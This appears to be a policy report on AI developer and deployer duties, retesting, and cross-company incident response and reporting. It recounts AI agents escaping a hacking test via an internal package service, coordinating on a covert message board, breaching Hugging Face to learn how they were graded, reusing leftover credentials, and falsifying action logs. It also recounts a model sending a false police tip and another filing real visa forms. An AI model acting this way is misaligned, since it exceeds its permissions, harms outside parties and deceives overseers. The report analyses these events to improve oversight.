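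Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between the three roles, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many parties. A document written at release describes a model before deployers connect it to anything else, so it is least informative about the most capable systems.

### American practice rests on contracts

No general US law requires a developer to pass its test results to the companies that build on its model. Koonin (2026) describes the federal approach since January 2025 as a "light touch". In December 2025 the administration issued an order that sought to override state AI rules, and in March 2026 it urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. The June 2026 order on testing covers what developers share with the government, so it does not directly help organizations that use a model, such as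 hospitals.

State legislatures have been more active, introducing more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacting almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision systems, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Deployers can read the reports that California's frontier law requires, but the assessments behind them concern catastrophic risks, so they are little help with triage.

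A deployer must therefore negotiate for the six items. A large hospital system may get a fixed version and advance notice of changes into its contract, while a small clinic usually has to accept standard terms. A contract can be more specific than a statute, for example by naming the contact and the number of days' notice. But the deployers least able to test a model themselves also have the least power to demand information about it.

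### Changes that void an earlier test

Whoever makes a change should retest whatever the change could affect, and each company whose product depends on the result should retest its own use.

| Change | Why the earlier result no longer holds | Who retests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training on new data can weaken the model's general safety behaviour | The company that fine-tunes, with the developer's safety tests if possible |
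| New tools or permissions | A wrong answer can become a wrong action | The party that grants them |
| Removed safeguards | The earlier result may have depended on them | The party that removes them, after consulting the developer |
| Silent model update | The evidence describes a model that the deployer no longer uses | The developer before the update; the deployer on its own task |
| New group of users | They ask different things and may not notice errors | The deployer |

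Fine-tuning is the easiest of these to underestimate. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment which found that training on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge notes should therefore test the model's safety behaviour as well as the quality of its discharge summaries. The hospital may not know how to run the safety tests, so the developer should offer them as a service.

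New permissions can change how dangerous a system is, as they did with MCAS. An assistant that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign becomes far riskier once it can send them to the pharmacy. A developer that adds this tool for all its customers should test it first, and each deployer should keep the tool switched off until the deployer has done its own test.

A test result can become invalid when a new group of people starts using the software, even if the software stays the same. Nurses who use a triage assistant will recognise an absurd suggestion, but patients who use it at home may not. Children describe symptoms differently from adults, and people writing in a second language may leave out important details. The deployer has to retest the software for new users because the developer usually doesn't know that the users have changed.

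A silent update is the only change on the list that the retesting party may not know about. A deployer can check for one by running a small, fixed set of cases every week and looking for changed answers. A model's answers often vary even without an update, so the deployer should first run the set several times on the known version to learn how much variation is normal.

### Whether the duties should all sit downstream

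Deployers have to do a lot of retesting, but a regulator that responds by putting all the safety duties on them could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this could happen.

The game has two firms, a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both, and the firms agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to a safety level b0, and the specialist raises it to b1. The product earns revenue in proportion to b1. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, and either firm can walk away, leaving both with nothing. If d is the developer's share of the revenue, r the revenue per unit of safety, and c0 and c1 the firms' cost rates, the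 profits are:

- Developer: d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²
- Specialist: (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

The paper's worked example sets r, c0 and c1 to 1. The firms bargain over how to split the revenue, but fixing the split at half each makes the arithmetic easier and leads to the same final safety levels. With no rule, each firm adds safety until the next unit would cost more than the firm's half of the revenue from that unit. Each firm stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

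Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 0.49. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its entire cost.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
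| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but when the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. The paper proves that whenever both firms receive some of the revenue, there is a minimum somewhat below the level they would have reached without a rule that makes the product less safe. A minimum at or above that level cannot make it less safe.

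In the last column, both firms earn more than with no rule. A promise from the specialist could not have achieved this, because once the developer has invested, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The result assumes that customers pay for safety, that a single number measures it, and that the regulator can observe that number and punish any shortfall. It also assumes a single developer that can predict how the specialist will respond. The theorem covers only safety, with squared costs, although backfiring also appeared when the researchers simulated firms that invest in performance too. The paper contains no data on real firms. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law.

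The least realistic assumption is probably that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer skips. A company that summarises doctors' notes can validate the summaries and monitor errors, but it can't repair a weakness that came from the model's training. If a real developer did less safety work, the specialist might formally meet its legal minimum and still inherit the weakness, so the harm could be larger than the game implies. However, a developer with many customers and strong rivals has reasons to keep its model safe that the game doesn't include.

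The argument for giving these duties to deployers is that only they see how people use a model. Goh and colleagues give the example of an aerospace parts maker, which may care little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers. The priorities are reversed for a companion chatbot, so no developer could choose one pass mark that suits both. Reed and colleagues agree that the business using a system understands that use best, and would keep it primarily responsible. But they add that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, and would allocate duties according to what each party contributes, knows and can control.

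Deployers must run some of the tests because some faults depend on how a model is used. This is no reason for developers to run fewer, since the faults that deployers are worst at finding come from the model itself. A sensible division makes developers responsible for faults that would appear in any product built on the model, and deployers responsible for those that depend on the use.

Until December 2027, European law places duties on developers but not on providers or deployers of high-risk systems. In one of the paper's simulations, regulating only the developer made products slightly safer in all three markets it modelled, so the delay does not create the arrangement that backfires, in which only the companies using a model are regulated. American hospitals are closer to that arrangement, because they already answer for patient care while no federal law holds the developer to a matching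 standard.

### A hospital, an update and 750 cases

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that reads emergency department intake notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A nurse makes the final decision. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Before launch, senior nurses agree on the correct urgency for 750 past cases. The assistant rates 30 of them (4%) as less urgent than they were. The hospital records the model version, the instructions it gave the assistant and every answer.

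Some months later the developer announces an update and truthfully reports that the new version does better on general medical questions. But nobody knows yet that its error rate on this hospital's notes has risen to 6% because it reads the local shorthand less well.

A quick check of 100 cases will not settle the matter. The hospital would expect four errors from the old version and six from the new, but the old version would make six or more about 21% of the time by chance. If p is the old error rate and q the new one, the number of cases needed is roughly:

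n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

The constants are set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 680. With 750 new cases, the hospital would expect 30 errors if nothing had changed and 45 if the rate had risen to 6%. If it investigates whenever it finds 40 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch this rise about 80% of the time. Detecting a rise to 8% would take only about 200 cases, and a rise to 5% about 2,600.

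The formula assumes the hospital knows the old error rate exactly. If the hospital had only a rough idea of that rate, it would need to compare the two versions on about 1,470 cases each.

Rerunning the original 750 cases takes less work because the nurses have already agreed on the answers. Suppose the new version corrects 11 of the old errors and makes 26 new ones, for a total of 45. If the two versions were equally good, there would be only about a 1% chance that 26 or more of those 37 changes would be new errors. Clinicians can also read the 26 notes in an afternoon and may notice the shorthand.

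All this depends on the developer telling the hospital when it changes the model. If it did not, and the hospital checked 25 live cases a week, collecting 750 cases would take 30 weeks. At 100 patients a day, the assistant would make about 420 extra wrong suggestions in that time, and the nurses would have to catch them.

An average can also hide a problem in one group. Suppose the update doubles the error rate for children, from 4% to 8%, and changes nothing for adults. If children are a tenth of the patients, the overall rate rises only to 4.4%. Detecting that rise would take about 15,000 cases, compared with about 200 if the hospital tested children separately. The hospital should therefore decide before launch which groups the model must not fail, then collect enough cases from each.

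After finding the shift, the hospital stays on the old version, sends the 26 cases to the developer's contact for faults, and rewrites its instructions to explain the shorthand. It should then test the new instructions on cases it has not used before, because instructions written to fix those 26 errors will do better on them than on new cases.

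## Detecting and stopping an incident that crosses company lines

The hospital in the last example could stay on its old model while clinicians read 26 faulty notes. An AI agent that has broken into another company's computers leaves much less time to respond, and the company that notices the damage often cannot control the agent. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the damage but had no control over the agents, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not know where they had gone.

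### Who can see an incident and who can stop it

An incident often involves a host as well as the developer, the deployer and the affected party. A host is a company whose computers run other people's models or programs, as Microsoft's do for Duke.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, outputs and reasoning of models on its own systems | Its own runs, and everyone's access to a model it serves |
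| Host | Accounts, machines and network traffic, but often not a program's purpose | A customer's account or machine |
| Deployer | Its product's logs, and the permissions it granted | Its product, and the credentials it issued |
| Affected party | Whatever reaches its own systems | Access to those systems |

Halting a run stops its agents but doesn't remove what they have stored elsewhere. On 19 July, agents built on a second unreleased OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Anyone who halts a run therefore also has to search for what its agents left behind.

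Revoking credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system) works even against an unidentified intruder, so it is usually the affected party's best first step. But it protects only the systems those credentials give access to. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then turned back to OpenAI's own networks and kept going until 19 July.

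A milder step is to limit access, such as by removing some tools or the internet connection. OpenAI's first step on 20 July was to block all outside connections from its research sandboxes. Withdrawing a model is the least targeted step because it also cuts off users who did nothing wrong, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. Even a model without customers can be hard to withdraw completely. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the breach, but it then found another version in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

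Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses every power listed in its row of the table. Anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see logs, halt a run or cut off a user. The developer can still publish a warning or a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Hosts and deployers keep their powers, but a person can misuse the model on their own hardware without a host or deployer, and then only the affected party can act.

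In July there might have been nobody to ask for a halt, because the attacker may have been using an open-weight model. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed.

Open weights also helped the defence. Hugging Face wanted AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator quoting attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI later turned off the same kind of filter for outside reviewers it had invited, after it blocked their work. A company under attack needs such access within hours, so developers should arrange it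 in advance.

### From the first sighting to the disclosure

The July incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, both with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but the agents had access to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal service for supplying software packages, and used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Agents had started doing this in training, before the test.

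The dates below follow the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, along with Hugging Face's own account.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
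| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline and rebuild it | OpenAI's security leaders, who miss the significance of the message board |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents are online again and start a new message board | Apparently no person at either company |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
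| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company knows the source |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flags odd activity in its own systems, and responders begin stopping the runs | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies find that they are holding the same stolen credentials | Both companies |
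| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI made the link 9 days after the breach began, 23 days after the first alert and about 55 days after the first internal observation, which OpenAI dates only to around 26 May. The 9 days would be 11 if we counted from 9 July, when the agents broke into a different company's application and began using it as a base.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems after about 46 of the 55 days. For most of that time, OpenAI could have prevented the breach without anyone else's help. Outsiders had also been involved before July. In May, agents doing unrelated work used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the later attack.

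### Where the warnings got lost

The team that saw the first warning may never have passed it on. Neither of OpenAI's two published accounts of the incident explains whether the team reported what it saw in May, or to whom. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post published the same day says, more candidly, that they "should have". A subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, may eventually reveal more.

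On 27 June the warning reached people whose job was to respond. They worked out that agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but still advised letting the run continue. Scanning a network can look like part of the assignment in a hacking test, which is probably why the alert didn't seem urgent. The responders did not know that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, which nobody discovered until 5 July.

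The responders in June had identified the message board, but OpenAI says that eight days later neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was apparent to the leaders handling the Artifactory compromise. The people who had to decide about restarting lacked information that was apparently held in the same part of the company. This resembles the shift change on Piper Alpha, where the crews discussed the pump but not the valve.

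OpenAI repaired the service and left the agents as they were. It removed a shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt Artifactory, which also happened to erase the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Within a day of the restart, agents had found another way out.

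A restart check that covered why the agents had left the test would have led to the tasks themselves. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Repairing one route did not stop agents that could not finish their tasks from looking for another. Anthropic's January incident, in which a model had broken its own target, followed the same pattern.

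One handoff that week did work. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have a familiar routine for reporting a flaw to a product's maker, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to send. OpenAI seems to have had no such routine for warning other companies that its agents had been getting out of their tests.

By 17 July each company had part of the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI knew that its agents had recently taken over an internal service, but it asked Hugging Face the same thing any customer would, whether its own data was affected. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory, though it is unclear when. On 10 July its systems had also blocked some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. If either company had suggested that the agents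 might be OpenAI's, the two might have matched their evidence three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered by luck that their incidents were connected. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. If Hugging Face had been slower to revoke the credentials, the request would have looked like an ordinary courtesy, and the companies might have taken longer to find the connection.

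Smaller affected parties had to wait longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had entered four accounts on four public services, which OpenAI did not name, and that OpenAI "would notify" the owners directly. One affected party, a customer of the cloud host Modal, had left an application open to anyone, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was intact. Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents shut out of the application, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An affected party can ask a host for help without knowing who the attacker is, which makes hosts useful in the early hours of an incident.

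### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at the company and were not paid, but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

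Working from outside, Hugging Face inferred in its later timeline that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, because the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The reviewers, who had the transcripts, agree about the cheating but found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many already had the answer they needed to submit and believed, wrongly, that a grader would check how they had got it. Better protection for the solutions would therefore not have removed the motive.

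At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the reviewers' analysis had classed as the main coordinators. The reviewers suspect an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so it is unclear how well the lockout would have worked against the whole group.

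The reviewers also found that agents had falsified some records of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs visible to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, investigators should compare the developer's records with the affected party's, because an agent is less likely to have altered both.

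The review cannot establish how the warnings got lost. Its agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response, so the account of what the company's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. That account is fairly credible because it is unflattering, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The reviewers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

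### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is adding rules for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The rules will specify which behaviour triggers an escalation, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, have affected parties notified and approve a restart. OpenAI has not said publicly which roles will hold these powers.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. No such monitor ran on the tests in July. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The firmest change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

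The events of 19 July suggest how much the rule could help. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Assuming OpenAI rated the alert as severe, a pause under the rule at 12:33 would probably have prevented this.

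Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an hour could pass between an agent's action and the pause. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first got data out of its systems, but they did not run their own commands there until more than 11 hours after that first breach. A pause within an hour would have been too late to protect the first credentials but would have prevented nearly everything else.

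OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. It improved them using what it learned from this incident, so they would probably do worse on a new kind of incident. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of one new system, which the most capable training runs must use, at roughly 20%.

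The rule still depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The 27 June alert was accurate, and the responders knew its cause. But someone in the same position could decide that scanning was normal for a hacking test, dismiss the alert within the 30 minutes and still comply with the rule. OpenAI could prevent this by counting any alert about activity outside the test's boundary as a true alarm, whatever the test is about.

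OpenAI has also used its stop authority on a larger scale. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development work over safety. It did so partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own policy, which committed the company to a pause.

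These changes all operate inside OpenAI and do little for an outsider in Hugging Face's position. The 30 minutes start with an internal alert, not with a report from an affected company. OpenAI will coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate", with no deadline. It alone will decide when the agents can run again.

The first gap would take little effort to close. When a company reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent, every developer running hacking tests at the time could search its logs for that company's name and pause the tests if it finds unexplained contact. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the traffic on the agents' message board concerned Hugging Face, so a search on 16 July would very likely have found the attack if the people searching had known about the board. Such a search can produce results quickly, as Anthropic's search of its own records later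 that month showed.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for control incidents during training and evaluation. The title uses "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices build on NIST's existing guidance for computer-security incidents and fall into five stages. The table's right-hand column is largely based on objections from TechRadar's contributor.

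| Stage | What the practices ask of the laboratory | What remains for the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Be ready for incidents before they happen | Its own preparations, since the practices mainly address those who train or test agents |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity in the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network | Watching its own accounts and access tokens |
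| Respond | Shut down the unwanted behaviour and revoke credentials under the laboratory's control | Revoking every credential and permission in its own systems |
| Recover | Confirm containment before agents resume work | Protecting itself against a repeat |
| Report | Notify the government and the affected organisation | Making sure the laboratory can find the right contact |

The contributor mainly objects that the document addresses the laboratories and not the organisations their agents break into. By the contributor's count, four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent when it was affected. The count is informal, and the contributor works for a security company, which benefits when potential victims worry more.

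It was reasonable for the agencies to begin with the laboratories, because only they can halt a test and an affected company can already follow ordinary guidance on intrusions. But the July incident supports one part of the contributor's objection, that the practices' list of what to monitor leaves out accounts, permissions and tokens. The alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July concerned unusual activity in that layer, and the two companies made the connection a day later by comparing credentials. The agencies should add the layer to the list, which would help the laboratories as much as anyone else.

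The step in which laboratories confirm containment would have applied to OpenAI's restart on 7 July. A manager's signature would have changed nothing, because OpenAI thought it had contained the problem. It would have been more useful to run a few agents on unsolvable tasks against the rebuilt service for a day while staff watched for attempts to leave, since agents got out within a day of the actual restart.

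Affected organisations also need to keep their records long enough to investigate intrusions they learn about late. The contributor writes that many keep logs for 90 days, while OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. An organisation that learns of an intrusion that late may have only days left to save its evidence, or may already have lost it. Hugging Face could compare credentials with OpenAI on 20 July because it had detected the intrusion itself and kept its own record of what the agents took.

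## Reporting incidents and having them investigated

An organisation with good logs can see that something broke into its systems, but it usually needs the developer to tell it that the intruder was an AI agent. Most of the rules on whether a developer must also tell a government predate the incidents of 2026, and few of those incidents fit the rules.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

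The July breach illustrates the difference between response, reporting and sharing. Hugging Face was responding when it asked the cloud host Modal to shut the agents out of an application, and OpenAI was reporting when it notified European authorities. Anthropic would have been sharing if it had warned other testers in July that its models were reaching outside systems. A single rule for all three would work badly, because a call to a host has to go out within minutes, on incomplete facts, while a regulator can wait a few days for more reliable information.

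The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so the agreement gave Anthropic no route for warning the UK's AI Security Institute, though Anthropic could have contacted the institute directly.

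### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Three delays can follow an incident: the time from the event to its detection, the time from detection to the developer's report to an authority, and the time from detection to the developer's notice to the affected party. A complaint that a company "took months to report" may refer to any of these delays, which have different remedies.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as it had been assigned to do. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The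 Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which carries ABC News reporting. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the police account of what followed. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the testing process responsible, and notified the police on 7 October. The White House heard on 9 October. The tip therefore went undetected for 72 days, and the police were notified nine days after its discovery and the White House 11 days after. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the police notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. Those checks may explain most of the nine days.

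Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and nearly nine-tenths of it had passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. Anthropic had been searching its transcripts since 23 July, but it started with hacking tests that were supposed to be offline and only later searched tests that used real websites. An earlier search could have alerted the police two months sooner, compared with about a week for a faster notice after detection.

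The same search found the visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

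Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. The company withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considers these cases much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents. That is reasonable for an incomplete form, but a false witness statement that got past the spam filter could have done real harm.

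| Case | Event to the developer's detection | Detection to telling the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | Roughly four to five months for the one in May; up to two months for those in August | Under three weeks |
| Incidents in Irregular's tests | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach | 9 days | Same day |

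OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, close to Philadelphia's total of 81 days. That figure alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or to report it. Any official incident report should therefore give separate dates for the event, its detection and each notice.

### When the legal clocks start

The reporting rules in force or due to start soon set different deadlines and define an incident differently, and the definition usually matters more.

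| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Time allowed | Starting point | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Provider becomes aware | National market surveillance authority |
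| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Not fixed in days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed the safety chapter | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
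| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | "Critical safety incidents" in four categories | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
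| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, undefined | "Immediately" | Not stated | Federal government and affected parties |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027. After that, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system it uses will have to tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.

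None of the binding deadlines in the table applied to the Philadelphia tip. Nobody was hurt, so it fell well outside California's categories, and SB 53 may not cover a model as small as Haiku. New York's law had not taken effect, and the White House made its statement two days after Anthropic told the police. If the state laws had covered the tip, the deadline would have been 1 October in New York and 13 October in California. Anthropic notified the White House on 9 October, which would have been too late for New York but in time for California.

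The state and European reporting deadlines all run from when the developer learns or decides something, so none applied during the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. This favors careless companies, because a developer that never reads its transcripts never triggers a deadline. Running the deadline from the event itself would be unfair to a company that could not have known about it. A better remedy is to separately require developers to review, within a set number of days, every test in which a model could reach the internet.

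The state and European rules in the table also do not require a developer to notify affected parties. Ordinary data-breach law usually requires the organisation whose data leaked to report the breach, and that organisation may face its own deadline while the developer has most of the facts.

Definitions can also excuse a developer from reporting an incident. Under the October guidance, a control incident requires an agent to breach limits its operator set, so an operator that sets fewer limits will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic had not forbidden Haiku to submit forms, so the false tip may not qualify, although the State Department case probably does.

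### California, the EU and the Hugging Face breach

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research institute.

California's answer is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. Three of the law's four incident categories require serious physical or economic harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The agents had broken into a company's production systems, but nobody was hurt and nobody has suggested losses near a billion dollars.

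The remaining category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In my reading of the law, this was the hardest category for the state to decide. The outside reviewers found agents falsifying records of their actions, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But the known falsifications were small tests, and officials could easily conclude that they did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

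Europe's Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, that sets no minimum for casualties or financial damage. A break-in at another company fits this category much better than one with such minimums. OpenAI's notice does not settle whether the company had to give one, partly because most of the agents used an unreleased model and it is less clear how the EU's duties apply before release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on general sale two days before the breach.

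New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition than the one now due to take effect. The earlier version covered a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The breach would have been much more likely to meet that definition.

EU rules also required little follow-up after an incident was notified. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The public learned about this year's incidents mainly from companies, government testers and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

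### GovAI's seven recommendations and the case against broad triggers

In a brief of 18 September, GovAI asked legislators to make seven changes:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which agent, and whose, took an action.
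5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
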